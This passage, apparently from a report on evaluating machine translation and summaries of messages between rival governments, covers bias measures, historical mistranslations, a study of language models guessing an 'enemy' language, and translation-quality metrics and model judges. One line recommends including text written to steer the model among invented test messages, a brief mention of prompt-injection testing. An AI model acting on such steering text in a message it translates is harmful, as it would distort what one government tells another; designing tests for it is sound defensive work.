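The weights can be too low for points that serve the same purpose. If a message contains two friendly gestures, deleting either one may change nobody's reply, while deleting both changes many. Each gesture then gets a weight near zero, and a summary that omits both passes. The organisers should therefore also delete related points together, especially friendly ones.

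The older pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, weights each point by how many human summarizers include it. It is cheaper and works well for news, but if the summarizers are hurried officials who all leave out an offer to meet, the method gives that offer no weight.

A model could list the points in thousands of messages and check the summaries against those lists. But a model that drops "on Monday" or "in the northern sector" from a summary may also drop it from the list, and the summary would then pass. So people should write the lists for a sample of the messages.

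## Equal treatment of both sides

Translation between two parties is even-handed when the errors in each party's messages are equally large and shift the meaning equally far in any given direction, such as toward hostility, firmness, deference or support for a territorial claim.

### Measuring a lean

An evaluator can measure a lean with the signed shift from the firmness test, this time with readers rating whole messages for hostility from 0 (friendly) to 10 (openly threatening). A plus now means that the translation made the message more hostile. The evaluator averages the shifts, $s$, for party A's messages, does the same for party B's, and subtracts:

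$$D = \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

If $D$ is above zero, the translation has made A look more hostile, relative to B, than the two parties' own words did.

Suppose two governments, A and B, exchange ten messages each about a closed border crossing, and the translator changes four from each side. In one of A's messages, the translator changes "We insist that you reopen the crossing" to "We would like you to reopen the crossing". In one of B's, it changes "would like" to "insist". Each change moves the rating by two points.

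| | A's messages | B's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages changed | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average size of the shift, ignoring direction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average signed shift | −0.8 | +0.8 |

$D$ is −1.6, so the translator treats the two sides unequally, although the first two rows alone don't show this. Its translations make A sound patient to B's leaders and B sound pushy to A's leaders. With ten messages a side and shifts this scattered, chance alone would produce a gap of a point or more only about one time in twenty.

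$D$ can also be zero when the translation is bad. If the translator hardens both sides' messages by two points, it treats them equally but makes the quarrel worse. $D$ is also zero if A's messages contain large errors that cancel out and B's contain none, even though A gets worse service. An evaluator should therefore report all the figures in the table alongside $D$.

### Whom the interpreter works for

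At formal talks, each interpreter normally translates her own side's words, so bias can come from two people with opposite loyalties. On the hotline, each government instead translated the messages it received. Professional codes still call for neutrality. In 2012, interpreters' and translators' associations published a field guide telling civilian interpreters and translators in conflict zones to serve all parties equally.

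Research on wartime interpreters suggests that treating both sides equally is hard. Zrinka Stahuljak interviewed Croatians who had interpreted for European monitors in the war of 1991–92. Their job required neutrality, but they belonged to one of the warring sides and wanted foreigners to understand what was happening to it. Mona Baker argued in 2010 that the parties to a war tend to cast interpreters as either loyal or suspect, which leaves little room for neutrality. This work relies on interviews and published accounts and doesn't compare recordings of the original speech with what interpreters said, so it explains why an interpreter might favor one side but not how much interpreters do.

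When one side brings no interpreter, the other side's interpreters control both terms of $D$. The American envoy Steve Witkoff used Kremlin interpreters in his meetings with Putin, according to a 10 May 2025 NBC News report that cited one US official and two Western officials (Fenbert, 2025, *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*). *When Words Are Weapons* (The Professional Interpreter, 2025), a working interpreter's blog post, points out that a delegation's own interpreter is also its witness, who notes tone and timing as well as words. The post gives no example of a sentence that a Kremlin interpreter changed, and US officials would have trouble finding one without a recording or an American linguist in the room.

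Both sides had interpreters at the talks between senior American and Chinese officials in Anchorage, Alaska, in March 2021. *When Diplomacy Is Lost in Translation* (Wu, 2021) translates a catchphrase used by one Chinese representative as "We Chinese Aren't Buying It!" His interpreter, Zhang Jing, said "This is not the way to deal with the Chinese people." She won praise in China, while critics there accused the American interpreter of sharpening language that was already strident. If both descriptions are right, the Americans heard a milder version of what the Chinese side said, and the Chinese heard a harsher version of what the Americans said. But Wu quotes nothing from the American interpreter, and one softened phrase can't show how interpreting changed the tone of the talks overall.

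A translator's fear can distort a message as much as loyalty can. In 1793 George III wrote to the Qianlong Emperor proposing relations between "brethren in sovereignty". In the Chinese version, the British were coming to pay tribute, and their envoys had been ordered to be careful, respectful and liked. Wu cites the historian Lawrence Wang-Chi Wong, who thinks the translator was probably José Bernardo de Almeida, a Jesuit living in Beijing, for whom a frank translation could have been dangerous. Because the translation made the king's letter more deferential, a hostility rating would miss the change or count it as an improvement.

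### One ministry and two audiences

A government can also introduce bias when it translates its own statements. *'Translators and traitors'* (Bell, 2022) compares statements by China's foreign ministry with the ministry's own English versions.

| Subject | The Chinese, in a closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| What Australia should do to repair relations | "must unswervingly remain committed to" four points | "stick to" them |
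| American wars in the Middle East | The US "wantonly launched" them | The US "has launched" them |
| A warning over Taiwan | Those who play with fire "will get burned" | They "will perish by it" |

Bell argues that the versions differ because Beijing increasingly writes the Chinese texts for readers at home. A stern Chinese text keeps Beijing from looking weak towards Australia, while a calm English one leaves room for better relations. Over Taiwan, the English version was harsher because it had to deter Washington, and the Chinese was milder so that the public would not expect a retaliation that Beijing did not intend.

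This account is plausible but difficult to disprove, because it can explain a softer translation and a harsher one equally well. Bell picked examples that had already caused controversy, and he accepts that many of the ministry's discrepancies come from poor checking. He also notes that the Chinese phrase behind "must unswervingly remain committed to" is sometimes much less commanding.

Using official translations as the reference can mislead an evaluator. A model that kept "wantonly" would depart from the ministry's English, and the evaluator might conclude that the model makes Chinese messages harsher. Independent translators should produce the reference translations.

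### The Japanese cables of 1941

The United States and Japan negotiated for eight months before the attack on Pearl Harbor over trade, Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy, and its troops in China. American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic telegrams throughout the talks and called the resulting intelligence Magic. Komatsu argues in *Mistranslation of Decoded "Magic" Messages as a Contributing Factor in the Breakdown* that the translations made Japan look more aggressive and deceitful than the original telegrams did, and that this helped prevent a temporary deal that might have postponed the war until March 1942.

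| Subject | Japanese original, in a closer translation | American translation |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "we have decided to continue the negotiations" | Japan had decided "to gamble once more" on them |
| How long troops would stay in parts of China, if the Americans asked | "we have in mind 25 years" | "answer vaguely" that it should be 25 years |
| What Japan would do if the US fought Germany | Act "independently" | Act "automatically" |
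| Why Tokyo was sending a second envoy, Saburo Kurusu | It had told the public that he would help to conclude the talks quickly | It had told the public this "to make it sound good" |

The third error is the most serious, because it reverses a commitment. Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted to know whether the alliance bound Japan to join a war between the United States and Germany. Tokyo instructed its envoy, Kurusu, to offer Hull a paper on the subject, but Hull dismissed it as Kurusu's personal interpretation.

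Alwin Kramer, who headed the Navy's decoding section, thought that the Japanese described desperate situations more mildly than they saw them, according to Komatsu's *The Role of "Magic" Distortions in "Crisis Management"*. Such a belief would produce just this kind of bias, because a translator who holds it will make everything from Tokyo sound harsher and think she is being accurate.

Kramer told Congress that he knew of only two translation errors in the whole file. The best evidence against this claim comes from the American prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial. They had no reason to make the telegrams sound peaceful, yet they retranslated several of them and restored a missing passage that contained the word "independently".

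Some of Komatsu's other examples are weaker. He objects to "final proposal" because Tokyo had another proposal in reserve, but the Japanese phrase, *saishuteki joho-an*, does mean something like "final concession proposal". "Answer vaguely" is a distortion, but the foreign minister had told his ambassador to stick to the abstract phrase "necessary time". Komatsu also lists errors without counting the telegrams that the Americans translated fairly, so his list can't be used to calculate an average shift. Japan was reading American telegrams too, but the list doesn't cover Japanese translations of them.

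Historians disagree more about how much the translation errors affected American policy than about the errors themselves. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 book on Pearl Harbor became the standard account, thought the American translations were milder than the originals. Komatsu replies that she knew no Japanese and had not compared the two versions. Robert Butow argued in 1961 that Japan's actions rather than its words guided Washington. Kislenko (2001), reviewing Komatsu's book, calls its list of mistranslations impressive but expects many historians to reply that other political, economic and military factors influenced American policy far more.

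Komatsu's own account contains evidence for that reply. Hull said he dropped the temporary deal mainly because of Chinese and British objections. The day before, the war secretary, Henry Stimson, had reported that five Japanese divisions had embarked on 30 to 50 ships, which made President Roosevelt furious. The army's original report, also in English, described a more or less normal movement of 10 to 30 ships, which Stimson exaggerated when he paraphrased it.

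In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Moriyama accepts that Magic contained many mistranslations but puts more blame on its readers. In July 1941 the Japanese foreign minister sent telegrams to his ambassador in Berlin making excuses for not joining Germany's war on the Soviet Union. He wrote them in English, so nobody could mistranslate them, but Stimson still took them as proof that Tokyo and Berlin were gleefully fooling the United States. The translators were probably biased, at least in the telegrams that Komatsu lists, but their readers already had the same bias.

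### Recipes for the enemy

Language models also make assumptions about who is on which side. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, September 2026) reports an experiment that asked eight models to translate an English recipe without naming the target language. The requests, written in 17 languages, referred only to the language of an "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, "neighbour". The recipe was either for a national dish, such as borscht for Ukraine or shakshuka for Israel, or for pancakes, which aren't tied to any one country.

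There were 196 different requests, and each model answered each one ten times, giving 15,680 responses. GPT-4o sorted these into six outcomes: a translation, a change of style only, an unchanged recipe, a question about which language to use, a refusal, or nothing.

Most models guessed a language instead of asking, though some guessed far more freely than others. The table shows how many different pairings of request language and chosen language each model produced.

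| Model | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 41 |
| GLM-5 | 42 |

The eighth model, Mistral Large, also produced few pairings and almost stopped translating when the request said "coloniser". Claude and GPT-5 asked for clarification most often. Outright refusals were rare.

Russian was the most common choice after English for nearly every model and wording. All eight models answered Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani requests in Russian, Hebrew ones in Arabic, Portuguese ones in Spanish and Thai ones in Lao. None of the reverse pairings, such as answering Arabic requests in Hebrew, appeared in all eight models. No model fell back on the language of its developer's country. The choices were more concentrated for pancakes than for national dishes, presumably because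 a national dish gives the model another clue.

Gorovaia and colleagues found that Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 were among the models that most often explained their choice of language, usually by referring to a conflict. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen seldom did. These results don't support the abstract's claim that Chinese models choose silently. When GPT-5 did choose a language, its choices resembled those of the Chinese models more than those of the other American ones.

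At temperature zero, ten answers to one request will mostly be the same, so the effective sample is closer to 1,568 answers. Another model sorted the answers, native speakers did not check several of the translated requests, and the researchers report patterns without significance tests. They add that a model may choose Russian because of its training text, not because it takes a position.

The experiment tested which side a model assumes is the enemy, not whether it translates that side's messages fairly. A ministry would normally name the target language anyway. But one word in an instruction was enough to make a model guess who was fighting whom, so an operator should keep words like "enemy" out of instructions.

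A 2025 study by Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, which Gorovaia and colleagues summarize, provides more direct evidence of a lean. Hebrew-to-English translations of controversial texts leaned left and English-to-Hebrew translations leaned right, although not consistently across models. $D$ detects opposite shifts like these, but an error rate does not.

### The islands in NHK's subtitles

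On 10 February 2025 an employee of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, noticed that Google's translation software had put phrases meaning "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Diaoyu Islands under Japanese control" in the Chinese subtitles of an English news programme. Japan controls these islands and calls them the Senkaku, and China claims them as the Diaoyu. NHK had warned viewers that the translations were automatic and might be imperfect, but it shut down the subtitles in all nine languages that day, according to AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). A check of the previous week found similar cases. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, blamed "unstable translations" and said that NHK urgently needed its own system, according to AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

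The fault in the subtitles was that a Japanese broadcaster appeared to use the rival claimant's name for the islands, although the subtitles referred to the right islands and placed them in a Japanese prefecture. Diaoyu is also the usual name in Chinese, so a program that learns from Chinese text will tend to use it. Six months earlier, an announcer on NHK's Chinese-language radio news had done something similar on purpose, departing from his script for about 20 seconds to say that the islands were Chinese territory, according to a news report, *Senkaku is Chinese territory*.

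An even-handed rule would keep the name the speaker used, in both directions, and add the other name in brackets if readers need it. Using each reader's preferred name instead would make each government read its rival's messages as if the rival had conceded the name, even though that rule also treats the parties alike and $D$ could be zero.

### A name-swap test

To find out whether a model treats a message differently because of who sent it, an evaluator can attribute the same message to each side in turn:

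1. Write about 30 messages that either government could have sent, without places or events that would identify the sender.
2. Head each message "From A to B", and then make a second copy headed "From B to A".
3. Have the model translate every copy in a separate session, with the same instruction.
4. Remove the names from the renderings, shuffle them, and ask readers to rate them for hostility.

Both copies must have the same source language, or the language will reveal the sender. The heading can make either sender believable by describing the text as, for example, the sender's official Russian version. Readers must not see the names because their own loyalties would affect their ratings.

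The score for a message is the rating of its translation under A's name minus the rating under B's. The source needs no rating because it is the same both times. If a model writes "We expect the flights to stop" under A's name and "We demand that the flights stop" under B's, the source didn't cause the difference. Chance might have, since a model can word a message differently on each run. The evaluator should therefore have the model translate some copies twice under the same name, and count only differences larger than those between the repeated runs.

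Who sent a message can properly affect how the recipient reads it. "We will use all available means" is more alarming from a country with nuclear weapons. But the recipient knows who sent the message and can take that into account herself, so if the translator also strengthens the wording, she ends up counting the sender's identity twice. Kramer's rule about the Japanese was a correction of this kind. Giving his translators the same telegram twice, labeled first as Japanese and then as British, would have revealed the effect of the rule.

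The name-swap test won't detect bias that comes from the language. A model may flatten courtesy when it translates into Japanese and keep it when it translates into English, whatever names are at the top of the letter. The evaluator can separate this bias from bias caused by the names by comparing the name-swap average with $D$ for real messages. If $D$ is −1.6 and the name-swap average is −0.2, the names explain little, and the next things to check are the language pair and the kinds of letter each side writes.

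A party may also write text meant to steer the model, so some of the test messages must include such text. All the test messages are invented, so both governments can inspect the full set without either handing over its real correspondence.

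## Scoring by human annotators and automatic metrics

Panels of informed readers can measure force, firmness, ambiguity and bias, but they are hard to recruit and slow to answer. Developers of translation software mostly use cheaper methods. Bilingual annotators mark the errors in a translation and turn them into a score, or an automatic metric, a program that needs no human judge, scores the translation in seconds. Researchers designed these methods to compare translation systems over thousands of passages, but a ministry more often needs to know whether it can trust the translation of a single message.

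### Listeners and raters

Finding errors is hard even for people who know both languages. In a 1995 experiment with consecutive interpreting, Daniel Gile found that listeners missed real errors and also reported errors that the interpreter had not made. Ratings out of five are no more reliable, since the assessors in his 1999 test disagreed widely and their ratings did not correspond to their error counts.

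Trained raters still disagree. In a 2015 study by Chao Han, nine trained raters scored simultaneous interpretations by 32 interpreters, using separate scales for information content, fluency and expression. Some raters were harsher than others overall, and many were unusually harsh or lenient towards particular interpreters or on particular scales.

An evaluator can correct for a rater who is harsh with everyone by adding a constant to her scores, but this doesn't work for a rater who is lenient only towards one side's interpreter. That kind of bias is more worrying when the parties are rivals. With written renderings, the evaluator can at least remove the names before the rater sees the text.

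### Counting and weighing errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall rating with a list of errors. The annotator marks the exact words that are wrong, gives each error a category, such as omission or grammar, and decides whether it is minor, major or critical. A formula then adds up the errors:

$$\text{MQM score} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

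A lower score is better. Some versions count a punctuation error as only 0.1.

Error span annotation (ESA) is a shorter form of MQM. The annotator marks faulty words as minor or major errors but does not classify them by type. She then scores the whole passage on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". Rankings normally use the slider score, so the marks serve mainly to make her read closely before scoring.

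Suppose a commander promises safe passage to a relief convoy, and two systems translate his message into English:

| System | Translation | Errors | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "We will fire on the relief convoy on Thursday. Its drivers must carry papers, and each truck must fly a white flag. The road will close at dusk." | 1 major | 5 |
| B | "We will not fire on the relief convoy in Thursday. It's drivers must to carry papers, and each trucks must fly white flag. The road will closing at dusk." | 6 minor | 6 |

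System A scores better, although it turned a promise not to shoot into a threat to shoot and nobody would misunderstand system B's version. Giving critical errors a heavier weight, such as 25, would fix this example, but system A would score better again if the letter were long enough for system B to make 26 small slips. When the parties are rivals, a translation or summary with a critical error should fail, whatever else it gets right.

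Averaging hides such errors further. If a system reverses a negation in one passage out of 200, its average penalty rises by 5/200, or 0.025. A competing system's penalty would rise by the same amount if it made one extra grammar slip in every 40 passages.

MQM's categories cover some components of fidelity better than others. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) report in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that the core version has eight categories with 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200. They object that MQM classifies "unjustified euphemism" as mistranslation, when it seems to belong under style. For diplomatic messages, MQM's classification is better, because a minister who reads "regrettable" where the source has "criminal" has received a different message.

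Their own scheme, RATE, has a category for overtranslation, which usually means a rendering that is more specific than its source. Turning "territories" into "all the territories" would fit this category. But neither scheme records whether an error makes a message more hostile or friendlier, and both penalize the two equally, so an evaluator can't use the scores to find out whether a translator favours one side.

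### Thirty-four seconds or six minutes

An error count also depends on how long the annotator spends looking for errors. Popov and colleagues, most of whom work for the Russian technology company Yandex, took English texts from WMT's 2024 competition, along with Russian translations by a human and by the seven top-rated machine systems. Thirteen professional translators marked the errors using RATE, which grades severity from 1 to 5 and scores accuracy and fluency separately. Yandex's in-house annotators, who had good English but not necessarily translation training, marked the same translations using ESA.

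| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Yandex's in-house annotators, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. The professionals spent more than 14 minutes on each news passage. On average, they found 0.75 errors of the highest severity per passage, the level used in RATE for errors that severely damage meaning or readability.

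The professionals differed from WMT's annotators in skill, pay, time and method, so we can't tell from the study how much each mattered. But Yandex's in-house annotators used the same method as WMT's and still found five times as many errors. The choice of annotators and the time they spend probably matter more than the marking scheme.

The annotators' time and skill also changed the ranking. On this sample, WMT's scores could not separate seven of the eight translations, while the professionals' scores sorted the eight into seven levels. The human translation was the most fluent, but two machine systems scored higher on accuracy. Yandex's own system, one of the eight, ranked between third and sixth on the professionals' measures, so there is little sign that the researchers favoured it.

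They also ran two automatic error detectors. xCOMET-XXL found 33% of the errors the professionals had marked, and GEMBA-MQM, which used GPT-4o, found 44%. The study covers only translation from English into Russian by systems from 2024, and GPT-4o is an old model.

### How the programs reach a score

Programs that look for critical errors give a yes-or-no verdict, but most automatic metrics give a number. The oldest ones count shared words. BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation, meaning a human translation of the same source. It works out what share of the translation's single words also appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares as follows:

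$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share for runs of $n$ words, and $b$ is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. If the reference is "We will not withdraw our troops before Friday", two translations score like this:

| Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will now withdraw our troops before Friday" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
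| "Our forces will stay where they are until Friday" | 3/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The first translation reverses the message by using "now" in place of "not", yet it scores 59 points out of 100, nearly twice the 30 points that Bansal and colleagues treated as usable. The second translation is correct but scores zero. Real programs adjust for shares of zero and usually score whole documents, which makes such results less extreme, but the faulty sentence would still score far higher than the correct one. A similar metric, chrF, counts shared runs of letters, so it penalizes a word with a different ending less.

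BERTScore compares words by meaning, so "troops" and "forces" count as a near match. It turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, pairs it with the word in the other text whose numbers are closest, and averages how close the pairs are.

Learned metrics are trained to imitate human ratings. COMET, the best known, turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a final layer combines these into one score. Training adjusts the model until its scores come close to those that people gave to past translations. The 2022 version learned mostly from ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. A learned metric can therefore pick up the habits of its raters. If they overlooked missing hedges, its training did not teach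 it to penalize such omissions. xCOMET and MetricX are newer learned metrics, and xCOMET also marks the faulty words.

Reference-free metrics, such as COMETKiwi, are the only automatic metrics that can check a new message on a live channel, because no reference translation exists for it yet.

Model judges are general language models prompted to grade translations. In GEMBA-MQM, the model receives the source, the translation, a short description of MQM and a few worked examples. It lists the errors with their severity, and the MQM formula turns the list into a score. The list can be more useful than a bare number because a linguist can check each item, but the judge can invent errors as well as miss them.

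### When the reference is wrong

BLEU, BERTScore and COMET all rely on the reference being correct. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked the quality of human references using WMT's MQM annotations from 2022 to 2024, which cover the references as well as the machine translations. Depending on the campaign, 19% to 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error. In 2024 the references came second, sixth, eighth and ninth in their campaigns, and a machine system came first in all three language pairs.

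They then tested what a faulty reference does to a metric. They kept each machine translation as it was and corrupted the reference in one of seven ways. One was to swap names, as when "Vicente Siso's painting" became "Pablo Picasso's painting", and another was to flip polarity by adding or removing a negation. The test used 705 passages in each of three language pairs, from English into German, Chinese and Korean. For each metric, the researchers calculated a violation rate:

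$$\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M(h_i,r_i) < M(h_i,\tilde r_i)\big]$$

In the formula, $h_i$ is the machine translation of passage $i$, $r_i$ is the clean reference, $\tilde r_i$ is the corrupted one, and $M$ is the metric's score. The bracket equals 1 when the translation scores higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one. A good metric has a rate near zero.

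| Metric | Swapped names | Flipped polarity |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 6% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 5% |
| UniTE | 65% | 2% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% | 7% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 4% |

The swap was hardest to detect when it affected the fewest names, which is also the most common case in real references. In those passages the rate was 38% for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX. Swapped names also changed how the metrics ranked nine translation systems, reversing the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs under chrF and one to three under the two newest metrics.

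The chrF and BERTScore figures may be misleading. A reference with a wrong name should share fewer letters with a translation that has the right one. Instead, swapping names raised chrF by 43 points on average, and by the most where the fewest names changed. GPT-5.5 wrote the corrupted references, so the rest of their wording may have been closer to the machine translations. If so, the table overstates how often a wrong name by itself misleads a metric. Kim and colleagues' claim that no metric detects swapped names is also too strong, since xCOMET and MetricX scored the clean reference at least as high as the corrupted one in about three passages out of four.

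Violation rates for flipped polarity are low, but flipping the polarity of a reference lowered xCOMET's score by only 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typing errors that left the meaning intact lowered it by 0.33, or by 0.21 in the mildest version, which affected 30% of the reference. The typing errors changed far more of the text, so xCOMET's score seems to follow the amount of change more closely than its importance. In the convoy example, this pattern would favour system A again.

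The English–Greek experiment by Kalogeros and colleagues tested whether a metric detects a wrong name or a lost negation in the translation itself, which *REBEAL* does not test. COMETKiwi detected nearly all the planted errors of both kinds. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler errors, using 1,031 minimal pairs made from GPT-4o-mini's translations, each with one planted error. Some would matter a great deal in a diplomatic letter, such as dropping the subject of a sentence, writing "I" for "he", or turning a duke into a king.

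MetricX-24 did best overall. Every metric scored the original above an unrelated or scrambled translation, but each missed some of the planted errors. Classical Chinese often leaves out the subject, as in the invented sentence about the gas pipeline, so these errors are to be expected when a translator has to decide who is making a threat. Metrics may do better on modern languages, which supply most of their training data.

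### Model judges and human annotators

Model judges have improved a great deal since the version that found 44% of the professionals' errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, a later study from Yandex, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations. This let them measure how many of the errors marked by one expert another expert would also find, and hold programs to the same standard.

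| Who looks for errors | Expert's errors found | Expert's severe errors found | Own marks that match the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 47% | 65% | 44% |
| WMT's annotators | 12% | 27% | 62% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18% | 34% | 36% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 25% | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 with improved instructions | 52% | 75% | 46% |
| Three models combined | 60% | 82% | 46% |

The percentages are lower than in the earlier study, probably because the researchers matched errors more strictly and chose harder translations. In the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed the errors, and Claude then merged the lists. This judge found more of the errors marked by one expert than a second expert did.

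GPT-5.4 found twice as many errors with a brief description of RATE and two worked examples as with GEMBA-MQM's instructions. In a test, GPT-5.2 did better with examples that several experts had agreed on than with no examples, but slightly worse with examples based on WMT's quick annotations.

Two careful experts who know the scheme agree on fewer than half of the errors they mark, and each misses about a third of the errors the other considers severe. Some of those marks are matters of taste, and Gile's listeners reported errors that did not exist, so an error marked by only one expert isn't always real. But a ministry that relies on one checker, human or machine, should expect to miss serious errors.

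The combined judge's lead may be smaller in practice, because the researchers seem to have chosen their best instructions and models on the same 600 translations they report results on. They also tested the judge on other languages without further tuning. From English into German, it found 45% of the errors in WMT's annotations, against 32% for a second annotator. From English into Chinese, only 9% of its marks matched the human ones, though the human annotators had marked few errors and may have missed many.

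*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple (2026), compares four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, with human annotators in 70 language pairs and on two sets of WMT data. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.667 before they draw tentative conclusions. Agreement was below that level in most settings, both between people and between people and models. In some settings, a model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other.

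The models were weak at finding omissions, such as an offer to meet that had been left out of a letter. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the errors another annotator marked and penalizes extra marks, two people scored 0.36 against each other. Gemini scored 0.30 against people, and the other three models scored 0.06 to 0.15.

The models used as judges also ignored an explicit rule. In one WMT test, systems were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and government. Human annotators followed their instructions and gave these translations zero. The models had the same instructions but gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. This mistake would do no harm in a letter between governments, since diplomats write in Modern Standard Arabic. But if a ministry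 told a model to fail any translation or summary that drops a hedge, it would have to test the model on texts with hedges deliberately removed to find out whether it applies the rule.

Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict. The Yandex study used newer models, worked examples and, for its main test, one language pair with plenty of training text. The Apple study used a single set of instructions for each scheme and included languages with much less training text, such as Maasai. A judge tuned for one language pair and tested against several experts can be as good as an expert, but an untuned judge may be of little use in a language pair where it hasn't been tested.

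The best automatic judges run on companies' servers, and secrecy may rule out sending messages there. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own computers, can rank translation systems about as well as people would. However, ranking translation systems is easier than judging a single translated message.

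### What a top rank shows

WMT's human evaluations produce the most prominent public rankings of translation systems. In 2025, competitors and organisers entered 60 systems for 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Professional annotators judged half of the pairs, using MQM for two of them and ESA for the rest. The organisers picked difficult texts because systems had become too good for easy texts to separate them.

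WMT had published an automatic ranking three months earlier, which the human ranking replaced. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that generate many versions of each translation and submit the one that a metric scores highest.

Lavie and colleagues used the human scores to evaluate the automatic metrics. Model judges were best at telling which of two systems was better over a whole test, but simpler metrics that use a reference, including chrF and BERTScore, did better on single passages. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it. The result is a problem for approving individual messages automatically, because chrF and BERTScore need a human translation, which a live channel doesn't have.

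WMT (2026) planned several changes to that year's evaluation. Nearly every system would receive human judgments, and there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. Annotators would compare translations of the same text, a procedure that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. Many language pairs would have no human reference. Systems also had to follow instructions, such as using a glossary or a formal tone, and failing to do so counted as a translation error. That should make the results more useful to a ministry, which has its own approved terms.

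*In the Blind* (2026) analysed the data that WMT released afterwards, which cover 23 language pairs, 48 systems and 561,481 errors marked in the 2026 translations. Annotators graded 49.1% of these errors as major, which under ESA's definition includes serious changes of meaning, text that is difficult to read and text that is less usable. This percentage is a poor guide to the best systems, because the 48 included weak ones and the languages included Ladin and Northern Sámi, which have little training text. The released data also do not categorize the errors, so readers cannot tell how many of the major ones were reversed negations, lost conditions or awkward sentences.

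An automatic judge may have rewarded something other than fidelity in a 2026 translation competition. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents a model judge that ranked every entry in its part of the contest. Human translators who corrected a machine translation had the best average rank, 1.3, while those who worked from scratch averaged 13.3, below many machine systems. The judge may have rewarded polish or penalized translations that depart from the structure of the source. Its developers could not tell which without human judgments on the same texts.

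A system at the top of WMT's human ranking translated a varied set of difficult texts better than its competitors, in the annotators' opinion, which is a good reason to shortlist it. A system that fails badly on news will probably fail on diplomatic notes too. But the 2025 texts were mostly news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts, and the 2026 plan named news, social media and spoken dialogue, with a fourth domain undecided. Such texts rarely contain a carefully negotiated choice between "should" and "shall", as a diplomatic note can, and annotators who spend half a minute on a passage would probably not notice if a translator confused the two.

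None of the 23 language pairs in 2026 had English as the target language, and neither did any of the 16 that Lavie and colleagues analysed in 2025. On the hotline of 1963, the receiver translated each message, so Moscow could have used the English–Russian ranking to judge its translations of Washington's letters, but Washington could not have used it to judge its translations from Russian. To find out whether a system treats both sides equally, an evaluator needs results in both directions, for texts of the same kind. This also applies to question-answering tests and conversation checklists, which examine what the recipient understood.

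A ministry can get better evidence by paying for annotation of its own texts. The Yandex researchers put the cost of one pass by a professional using RATE at $48,920 for 10,000 passages, or about $4.90 each. At that rate, three professionals could independently mark 500 translated passages for roughly $7,300, though the rate is for Russian–English and may not hold elsewhere. If the passages came from real correspondence, the annotators would need security clearance, which would probably cost more than the marking.

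## Testing what the recipient understands and does

Error counts and automatic metrics compare two texts, but a ministry cares more about what its minister will believe and do after reading the translation or summary. A more direct test is to check the reader's understanding and decisions. The translation or summary passes if its reader would answer questions about the message, judge the sender's intent and choose a reply as a competent reader of the source would.

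A translator cannot guarantee how readers will reply to a message, but their replies are evidence of what they understood, as long as the readers of the original and the readers of the translation work for the same government and have the same background papers. If officials who read an offer in Russian would accept it, and equally informed colleagues who read it in English would reject it, the translation has probably changed the offer.

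### Answering questions from two texts

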